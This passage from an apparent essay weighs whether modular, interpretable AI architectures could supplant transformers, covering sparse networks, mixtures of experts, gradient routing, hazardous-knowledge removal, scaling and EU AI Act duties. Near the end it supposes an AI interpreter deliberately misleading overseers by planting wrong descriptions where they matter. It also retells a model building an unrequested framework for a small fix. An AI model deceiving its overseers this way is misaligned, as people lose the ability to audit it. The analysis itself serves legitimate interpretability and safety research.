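A network can also keep all its weights but use few neurons at a time, as Pathway's BDH does. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, that takes this much further. In each layer, only the eight most active of the 8,192 feed-forward neurons affect the output for any one token.

A language model described each neuron from sample texts, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61 per cent for those of a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50 per cent. In 14 of 15 further examples, fewer than about 50 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the sparse model's confidence in its next word, and the median was 12.

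The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the readable model needed eight times as many. That is much less overhead than OpenAI's method adds, though the two studies measure different things. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that larger models could add the extra neurons as a mixture of experts, so the model could skip most of them for each token. They haven't built such a model, and a model that writes simple stories needs far fewer concepts than a general-purpose one.

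Their model also bears on the dispute over superposition. When they trained a smaller dense block to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This supports the idea that neurons mix features because a network has too few neurons, which Cammarata's results from InceptionV1 count against. But the dense block was trained to copy a layer with many more neurons, and ordinary networks don't learn that way.

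Attention may be easier to thin out than the weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that cut the connections in attention to about 0.4 per cent of their original number in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no increase in loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer connections. This is the most promising result for anyone who wants to change large models, because the method starts from an existing model and doesn't make it less capable. But it leaves the feed-forward neurons as dense as before.

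### A microscope for ordinary models

Sparse networks could also help researchers study dense ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected the two with "bridges", simple learned translations between their internal numbers at each layer:

sparse activity ≈ f(dense activity)

dense activity ≈ g(sparse activity)

Training also rewarded hybrids of the two models for matching the output of the dense model alone. For example, the dense model could run the first few layers and pass its results across a bridge to the sparse model, which would run the rest.

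In one experiment, the team gave both models code with an opening double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that stores the type of mark, changed it to "single", and made the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change on a different task had a weaker effect.

Both demonstrations used four-layer models, and the researchers picked the channels by hand. A bridge to a frontier model would run into the same costs, because a sparse model that matched everything the large model does would have to be about as capable. The team suggests training the sparse model only on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception. That would cost much less, but someone would have to know which tasks to include.

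Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, also sees the method mainly as a research tool. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he says that having to train a readable model from scratch is a downside, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

Other researchers skip the second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a weight matrix W from a finished network and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices:

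W ≈ A × B

Each unit between A and B connects to a few inputs and a few outputs, so researchers can switch it off and trace its effects much as they would in a sparse network. The method worked on a 27-billion-parameter model, but the researchers replaced only one of its matrices. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices only in the smallest version of GPT-2, where they had to retrain the new weights to stop errors from building up.

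These tools have to compete with reading a dense model's neurons directly. Arora and colleagues found that neurons work as well as autoencoder features for tracing circuits, but this doesn't show that a dense model's neurons work as well as a sparse network's. OpenAI's dense circuits also consisted of individual neurons and channels, and they were still 16 times larger than its sparse ones.

A network with few connections isn't necessarily modular. The four main components of the circuit that closes quotations have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other tasks, so removing the four components to stop the model from closing quotations would probably impair those tasks too.

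## Whether networks can be divided into modules that stay separate

To make parts of a network removable, a developer has to stop tasks from sharing them. Tasks probably share parts of the circuit for closing quotations, for example, and ordinary training does nothing to keep tasks apart. Several groups have now trained models whose parts mostly stay separate, with a modest loss in performance at small and medium scale. But each part is still opaque inside, and the parts are often less separate than the headline results suggest.

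### How a mixture of experts works

The most common form of modularity is the mixture of experts, in which the experts take the place of the single feed-forward block in a transformer layer. The router gives every expert a probability for each token and uses only the highest few. Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and uses the top two. Its output is then:

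output = 0.5 × E1(x) + 0.3 × E2(x)

Here x is the layer's input for that token, and E1 and E2 are the two experts. Some designs rescale the two shares so they add up to 1.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model Alibaba released in 2026, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. For each token, the router picks 8 of a layer's 256 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. The model therefore has 10,240 routed experts but uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

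Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts. An expert that happens to get more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty to the loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a common form:

penalty = n × (sum over all experts of f × p)

Here n is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that go to an expert, and p is the average probability the router gives it. If four experts each get a quarter of the tokens and an average probability of a quarter, the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If both figures are 70 per cent for one expert and 10 per cent for each of the others, the penalty rises to about 2.1. Like the loss on text, the penalty has no term for meaning.

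### What the experts specialise in

Findings differ on what experts learn, partly because researchers look at different levels of detail. Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture of experts and grouped 1.2 million tokens by which experts the router preferred. The groups mostly corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so a single document's tokens were spread across many groups.

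In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to label hundreds of experts and concluded that they specialise in narrow tasks rather than in subjects or word types. One such task is closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics.

Differences between neurons inside the experts explain part of the disagreement. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron contributed when six models processed different kinds of text, such as medicine, maths and code, and picked the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

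Some neurons were important for only one kind of text. For each kind, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts contained most of these neurons, but those experts also processed other kinds of text. Subject therefore has a clear effect on how the network is organised, but different subjects share experts.

The divisions also depend on the format of a task. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text in the same category, the top neurons overlapped by only 35 per cent on average, compared with more than 60 per cent within a single format. Someone designing modules by hand would probably put all of medicine in one module, regardless of the question format.

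A practical test of modularity is to remove experts and see what the model can still do. Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of experts that their standard model used most for a given subject, such as maths or history. The model's scores on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, so even these experts could not handle the subject properly by themselves.

### Why joint training blurs the boundaries

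A small example shows why training doesn't favor separate modules. Suppose a model's answer is the sum of two modules' outputs, a and b. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. The squared error is (a + b − 1)², and its slope with respect to either output is 2 × (a + b − 1). Gradient descent therefore raises both equally until each reaches 0.5. The model's answer is then right, but neither module produces that answer alone. A model with a at 1 and b at 0 would be much easier to take apart, but it would have the same loss.

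Load balancing can make this worse, because many developers compute the penalty over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about chemistry, sending their tokens to a few chemistry experts counts as unbalanced, so the penalty spreads the tokens across more experts. Sorting tokens by word type largely avoids the penalty, because almost every document contains prepositions and names.

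The division of labour also keeps changing during training. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of three models saved at successive points in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The ranking of individual neurons by importance kept shifting even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable. Apparently, an expert can remain as important as before while the neurons that matter most within it change.

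### Experts trained apart

The surest way to stop experts from sharing work is to train them separately, as in *FlexOlmo*. Its developers, mostly at Ai2, started with a model of 7 billion parameters trained on public text. The owner of a private dataset copies that model's feed-forward blocks, places the copy beside the original as a second expert, and trains only the copy and its part of the router. Because the original expert and the attention layers stay frozen, every owner's expert learns to work with the same original, and the experts can then work together after merging.

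The frozen partner matters a great deal. In a version with four experts, leaving it out lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It averaged 52.4 across all the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. Because the other experts and the attention layers had never been trained on the news dataset, removing the news expert took away nearly everything the model had learned from that data.

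However, that guarantee covers only a dataset, not a subject. The researchers had removed news articles from the public text beforehand. Otherwise, the public expert would have learned from them too.

Joint training still makes better use of the same data. In the four-expert comparison, an ordinary mixture of experts trained on everything at once scored 51.5, while *FlexOlmo* scored 47.8. But the jointly trained model used twice as much computing power. When limited to the same amount as *FlexOlmo*, it got through only half the data and scored 46.3.

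A successor paper, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and solve problems. The researchers added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model. Swapping in a better code expert raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed the other six scores by less than 2 points. The merged model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on all the data.

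Keeping the experts strictly separate hurt training, though. With the shared layers frozen, reinforcement learning on maths made no progress. A tool-use expert scored only 20.3 on its own subject when its training could not adjust the layers that read and write tokens, compared with 46.4 when it could. Morrison and colleagues therefore let some of the training change the shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions when they merged the experts. This means an expert's data can affect layers that the whole model uses, so deleting the expert no longer removes all of its influence.

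Routing is another weak point. The maths expert and the original model together scored 55.8 on maths. The merged model scored about the same with all five experts running, but only 23.4 when limited to two per token. Since one pair can reach 55.8, the router is probably choosing the wrong experts.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing takes a different approach. It trains the whole network together but controls which weights each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the example:

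change in weight = −step size × mask × slope of the error

A mask of 1 leaves training unchanged, and a mask of 0 blocks it. In the example with two modules, a developer could block training of module b whenever the text is about viruses. Module a would then have to rise to 1 by itself, and deleting a would remove everything the model had learned about viruses.

This also helps with examples that nobody labelled. Once a gives the right answer, an unlabelled text about viruses produces no error for b to correct, so b learns nothing from it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It gives the method an advantage over deleting labelled documents, because deletion leaves the documents that the labels miss in the training data.

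Absorption can also make a module broader than its label. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the running total. That number also became linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words.

Their largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. This raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the neurons clearly mattered for ordinary text too. After a little retraining on ordinary text and two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

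*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, selective gradient masking, which also trains the rest of the network to work without the removable part. Text labelled as biology changes only the biology weights. The program sets those weights to zero for some of the text labelled as other subjects. All remaining text trains the whole network as usual.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, and deleted them after training. The model then did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because the deleted weights also held some biology learned from other articles. Relearning biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, a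 common method for removing knowledge from trained models.

The loss in performance was equivalent to training with about 5 per cent less computing power. That penalty is tiny compared with that of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, but it was measured in a very small model with only one removable subject.

Some knowledge leaks past the masks. In another test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that range is too small to predict leakage in a frontier model.

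*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several kinds of knowledge at once. The method adds small modules to each feed-forward block and uses data labels rather than a learned router to determine which module learns from which text. A developer can then turn modules on or off to make one model approximate five models trained on differently filtered data.

These masking methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on existing mixtures of experts. In each layer, it copies the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text can change only the copies, while ordinary text can change only the original experts, which have to work without the copies. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the copies. The developers then delete the copies and use a light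 version of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, after cleanup, with the removable experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| REX, without the removable experts | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
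| REX, without them, after further training | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone, after further training | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Putting the experts back into Qwen3.5 restores nearly all the hazardous knowledge, so they contain it. The whole procedure lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 82.4 to 77.2. Across the three models, most of the decline came from questions on biology and health, which suggests that the hazardous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge.

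Deleting the experts accounts for less of the improvement than the table implies. In Intern-S2, deletion alone lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3, and the RMU cleanup that followed caused most of the total drop. The choice of experts did matter, because removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect. But much of the hazardous knowledge had evidently stayed in the rest of the network.

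The last two rows also compare different situations. Jin and colleagues did the further training with the removable experts attached and deleted them afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that the training brought back. Someone who downloaded the released model would have to train it without them. The results are therefore most relevant to a company that wants to keep a full version for its own use and release a safer one.

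These modules come closer than most designs to the named, removable parts that the modular and readable outcome requires, because the developer decides what each one is for. But they cover only a few subjects, and their weights are still unlabelled. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate completely. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology.

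### Modules that form without labels

Useful modules can also emerge when developers encourage separation without saying what each module should do. *EMO* averages the router's probabilities over a whole document to select a limited pool of experts, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. The pool's size varies between documents, so the model learns to work with different numbers of experts. *EMO* also computes the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, which lets one document use only a few experts as long as other documents use the rest.

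Wang and colleagues trained a model of this kind with 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. Its experts specialized by subject, such as health, US politics, or reviews of films and music, although nobody had labelled the documents. Keeping only the quarter of the experts that worked best for a subject reduced the score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth reduced it by about 3. With the same reductions, the standard model lost about 10 and 15 points.

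With all the experts available, the separated model averaged only about 1 point less than the standard one across five groups of tests. Wang and colleagues also trained a quarter of the experts further and put them back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the smaller set had on its own, so independently updated parts still don't work together perfectly.

These tests show that a small group of experts can handle a subject, but not that knowledge of the subject is confined to that group. A company could save memory by loading only the medical experts, but deleting those experts might leave medical knowledge elsewhere in the model. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of selective removal as a future use.

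Neurons may also become more specialised without anyone trying to make them so. Herbst and colleagues tested how well single neurons in 12 models could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code. The best neurons in mixtures of experts did better than those in dense models, especially when the model used only a small share of its experts for each token. Neurons were less specialised in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

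The comparison favours mixtures of experts somewhat, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Still, a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters did better than a dense model of about the same total size, so a larger number of neurons probably doesn't explain the result. Companies use few experts per token to save computing power, and this may make neurons more specialised as a side effect.

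Some researchers go further and build hundreds of thousands of tiny experts. Gao and colleagues warn that having so many makes routing harder to balance and may leave more experts unused.

### Modules outside the network

Developers can also get modularity without changing a network, by building a system from several models, tools and ordinary programs. Suppose one model reads an invoice, a program checks the total, and a second model drafts a reply for a person to approve. If the company pays the wrong amount, a record of what passed between the parts can show whether the first model misread a figure or the program added incorrectly. The company can replace either model without retraining the other, and programmers can inspect the checking program line by line.

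For many businesses, this may be more useful than a readable network. But the record doesn't explain why the first model misread the figure, and it contains only what the models wrote to each other. Joint training could make those messages harder to understand, for the same reason that it blurs boundaries inside a network. If developers rewarded two models only for their final result, the models could develop an effective shorthand that meant little to people.

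A system of many small specialist models would be more modular than a single large one, but like swappable experts, it would fall short of the modular and readable outcome. Removing the translation model would predictably stop the system from translating, but explaining a particular bad translation would still require understanding the network that produced it. Under the four outcomes for 2036, such a system counts as no real change if it still relies mainly on transformers or hybrids.

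## Whether more modular and readable designs would still be scaled up

A more readable design could replace today's leading models only if a company built it at about their size. Researchers have tried most such designs only in much smaller models. If one of them worked well, companies would probably make it as large as they could afford, because they already have the computing power and some advantages appear only at large scale. But a large enough model is hard to understand even if every part has a name.

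### Reusing the data centres

Scott Alexander makes the case for continued scaling in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He argues that new approaches have proved useful when an old one stopped turning extra computing power into better results efficiently. He expects that leading companies won't risk a switch while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying alternatives that researchers have already proposed, after which scaling will continue "from wherever it left off". He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and a successor could start with existing data centres.

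Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has more doubts about scaling but also expects large computers to matter. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and saying that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

Moonshot went from Kimi Linear to the far larger Kimi K3 in about a year, which shows how fast a company can scale up a new design it trusts. But that design suited existing chips, whereas OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers would waste most of their capacity. Concept layers and mixtures of experts rely mainly on ordinary matrix multiplication, so existing data centres could run them much more easily.

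Alexander's argument isn't especially encouraging for readable AI. If progress stalled, companies would choose whichever alternative restored it, whether or not the design was readable.

### Gains that grow with scale

How much a new design helps can depend on the size of the model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which methods were responsible. In small models, the innovations they tested together reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10. Including other researchers' estimates for methods they hadn't tested still brought the total reduction to less than a factor of 100.

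Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, in sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets, they estimate that switching to transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else together only 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every scale they tested.

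If they are right, a good design can look unremarkable in a small trial, or even worse than the existing one, and only someone with a lot of computing power can find out how good it is. A design could also look good in a small trial and turn out worse at scale. Guide Labs' scaling study was too small to show which would happen with named concepts.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated a long way from tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has worked on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* judged such scale-dependent gains negligible, because letting the scaling exponents change over time barely improved its fit to published results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept the newer finding but suggest another cause: researchers may have developed methods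 that work at large scale because companies were scaling up at the time. If so, more effort on small models could have produced larger gains there.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this suggests that small models have benefited too. Part of the difference from Gundlach and colleagues' result may come from methods introduced after 2023, when their study ends.

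### A successor that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes expects the next approach to need far smaller budgets than today's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a brain-like AI to human level from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using for language models in 2022. He takes GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 operations, as the comparison, so his AI would need about 2 × 10^22, roughly a quarter of what Steerling-8B took.

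In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. At peak speed, that is about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, so his figures are at least consistent with each other. He doesn't defend them in the essay, and says they rest largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

Byrnes also thinks that getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, assumes millions. Byrnes's estimate is low because he thinks a brain-like system couldn't start by imitating human text. It would have to learn on its own, as AlphaZero did in board games, and whatever got it to human level would carry it further.

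In the most detailed reply under the essay, a commenter argues that a weaker and much less efficient version would come first. It might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does over a lifetime. Companies would run it on large clusters, perhaps combined with language models, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, which took many years of research to develop, and estimates that even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

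Another commenter argues that because evolution works by small changes that are each useful, partial copies of the brain's algorithm should be partly useful too. Byrnes replies that a partial copy may still do only what language models can already do, in which case it would attract little attention.

An inefficient first version seems more plausible, because neural networks developed that way. But Byrnes and the critics disagree less about scale than they seem to. He doubts that a successor would need a data centre but doesn't dispute that someone would use one. He lists more neurons, higher speed and large numbers of copies among the ways to improve on a human brain, and a company with hundreds of thousands of chips would have little reason to use only ten.

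Byrnes's cheap successor would also be hard to map, because he expects it to keep learning while in use. He also warns that researchers trying to replace language models with something more powerful often present their work as a contribution to safety, using terms such as "controllability" and even "interpretability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. Pathway makes both kinds of claim for BDH, promoting it as a better learner and as easier to interpret.

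### Whether size still pays

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, has a different objection to scaling. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, cites two of her examples. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent of the parameters. Hooker also finds smaller models outperforming larger ones across two years of entries to a public leaderboard for open models.

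These examples are weaker evidence against scaling up computing power than against scaling up parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much computing power to train despite having over 20 times as many parameters. The smaller models are also newer, and better data and methods can clearly outweigh size. But developers can use the same data and methods in a large model, and the largest open models have kept growing.

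Hooker's point about uncertainty has better support. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how well small models' results predict a larger model's performance on particular tasks, and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. A company can forecast its next model's loss fairly well and still not know what the model will be able to do.

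Even a predictable improvement may not be worth the cost. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel asks when the gains will stop justifying exponentially growing costs. As an example of unneeded capability, he retells the programmer Simon Willison's story of asking Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built a custom framework for running the app and taking screenshots before it changed two lines.

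Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that companies will expand in smaller steps, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns from each step before funding the next. When AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending.

A shortage of money would slow the construction of new data centres, but the existing ones would still be available. A successor to deep learning could therefore be as large as today's models, though the shortage would limit how much larger it could get.

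### Reading a model with a hundred thousand parts

Steerling-8B has 134,928 concepts, including those without names. At a minute each, a person could read descriptions of them all in 281 eight-hour days. Following how the model uses them is much harder. Up to 160 concepts contribute to each token, so a 1,000-token answer can involve 160,000 contributions. At five seconds each, a person would need about 222 hours to read the explanation of that one answer, and would still not know how the underlying transformer had set the concepts' strengths.

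People cope with large programs and organisations by grouping the parts. Fifty groups, each with 50 subgroups of 50 parts, would hold 125,000 parts, and a reader could find any one of them in three choices. But this helps only if someone can describe each group's job and the groups affect one another in limited ways. As a model grows, clear boundaries between its parts therefore become at least as important as readable labels.

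Developers could also have AI systems read a model's parts, as Guide Labs and Goodfire already do to label concepts and neurons. These systems are cheap enough to run on every part, but small error rates add up. If a system describes each part correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, an explanation that depends on 20 parts will have all 20 described correctly only about 36 per cent of the time. The mistakes may not be independent, because a system that resembles the model it examines could have the same blind spots, and a very capable one might mislead people deliberately.

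People can check some of a reader's claims by asking the reader to predict how the output will change when they alter a part of the model, then making the change and comparing the result. This is a little like checking a proof in Lean, except that Lean would catch a missing step. The test covers only what the reader reported, so it would not reveal a mechanism the reader left out.

Spot checks have a similar limit. If people checked 300 random descriptions and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong. In a model with as many parts as Steerling-8B, that could still leave about 1,350 bad descriptions. These might do little harm if they were scattered at random, but a dishonest reader would put them where they mattered.

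A large readable model would still be better than an opaque one, because an investigator who suspected a particular fault could find the relevant parts and test them. Showing that a model has no serious faults would take much more work, and at that scale people would depend on AI for most of it.

### Who would accept lower performance

A compute multiplier is easier to judge as a delay. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. If a readable design needs m times as much computing power as an ordinary one, its developer reaches the same performance later by roughly:

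delay in years = log(m) / log(4.1)

The 5 per cent penalty that Shilov and colleagues measured for a removable biology module would mean a delay of about two weeks. A multiplier of 2 would mean a delay of six months, and a multiplier of 100, the low end for weight-sparse transformers, over three years. If budgets only doubled each year, the last two delays would be one year and almost seven years. So slower scaling might reduce the pressure to grow, but catching up would take longer. The formula leaves out running costs, which a company pays every time someone uses the model.

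A developer worried about misuse might voluntarily accept a two-week delay, particularly if the design made it easier to show that a public version lacked dangerous knowledge. Six months is a lot to give up in a market where the leading developer changes so often. A developer might accept that delay if customers or regulators refused models whose safety nobody could demonstrate, but then the readable design would have to provide better evidence of safety than ordinary testing does, and none has yet done so for a leading model.

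Banks, insurers and employers have more obvious reasons to want explanations, since they make decisions that people can challenge. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. But many of these decisions are based on tables of meaningful facts, such as income and past debts, and Rudin's work suggests that a small readable model can often handle such data with no loss of accuracy. So demand from these industries could support a healthy market in readable models without affecting the largest general-purpose models.

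Governments can require every competitor to adopt a slower design at once. A company would then lose far fewer customers than if it adopted the design alone. But the requirement would apply only within a government's jurisdiction, and a country would hesitate to slow its own companies while foreign ones faced no such requirement.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a rule, but it doesn't require anyone to build a readable network. The EU amended the act in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties for "high-risk" systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, stayed the same. The table lists the duties most closely related to explanation.

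| Duty or power | Applies from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Technical details and a public summary of the training content |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | The fact that it is an AI, not how it works |
| Orders from the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Access to certain AI systems, and explanations relating to them |
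| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below | The AI's role in a decision about a person |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Among other things, enough transparency for the system's users to interpret its output |
| The same rules for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |

Companies that released a general-purpose model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the first duty in the table.

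Article 86 of the EU AI Act sounds most like a demand for readable AI. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or basic rights. Under *Article 86*, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this covers decisions that a human helped make, whereas the corresponding article of the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated ones.

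The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, people probably can't use the right it grants.

The wording also leaves room for opaque models. A bank could say that a model estimated an applicant's risk of default, that a low income and two missed payments counted most, and that an employee made the final decision. It might get those factors from a post-hoc method without knowing what happened inside the network. It is unclear whether courts will accept an explanation that may not match the model's computation. A ruling against such explanations would encourage readable designs more than the current text does.

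The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has more direct power over the leading companies. It can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," many systems built on the company's own general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. The law doesn't require the explanations to be based on the model's internal workings, so documents and test results may be enough.

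The high-risk rules could create stronger demand from the end of 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, and life and health insurance among the areas they cover. It advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed. Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they mainly gave Brussels more time.

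An exemption for older systems weakens the incentive further. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that kept its old, opaque credit model unchanged could therefore have fewer duties under the act in 2028 than a bank that had just replaced such a model with a readable one.

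## How likely a change is by 2036

Laws and customers can encourage readable designs, but companies can switch only if someone invents one that is good enough. One way to estimate the chance of that is to look at how often AI has changed its main methods, ignoring the details of individual proposals. By this measure, another advance as large as the transformer has about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2036. A modular and readable successor is far less likely, because a big advance can leave the old method in place or replace it with something equally opaque.

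### A base rate from the age of a method

In the essay that predicts continued scaling, Scott Alexander also estimates how soon the next big advance will come. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. His figures in Astral Codex Ten fit a simple formula. If a method has led for a years, then:

chance that it leads for at least t more years = a/(a + t)

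The formula follows from one assumption, that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the method's life. If the method is a years old and f is the fraction of its life already over, its whole life is a/f years long, and a/f − a years are left. The time left is more than t years whenever f is less than a/(a + t). Since f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance that the method lasts more than t more years is a/(a + t).

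The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within ten years is 10/19, or 53 per cent. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, so it is 16 years old and the chance of an advance on that scale within ten years is 10/26, or 38 per cent. The formula also gives his median waits of 9 and 16 years, which equal the methods' ages, and his 25 per cent chance of an advance within about 3 or 5 years, a third of those ages.

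Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than this. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones should take longer, but he argues that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, and AI research has grown unusually fast.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If deep learning dates from the late 1980s instead, it is about 38 years old, and the chance of an equally large advance within ten years falls to 21 per cent. It's also possible to count advances instead of measuring age. If they arrive at random, at an average of r a year, then:

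chance of at least one in ten years = 1 − e^(−10r)

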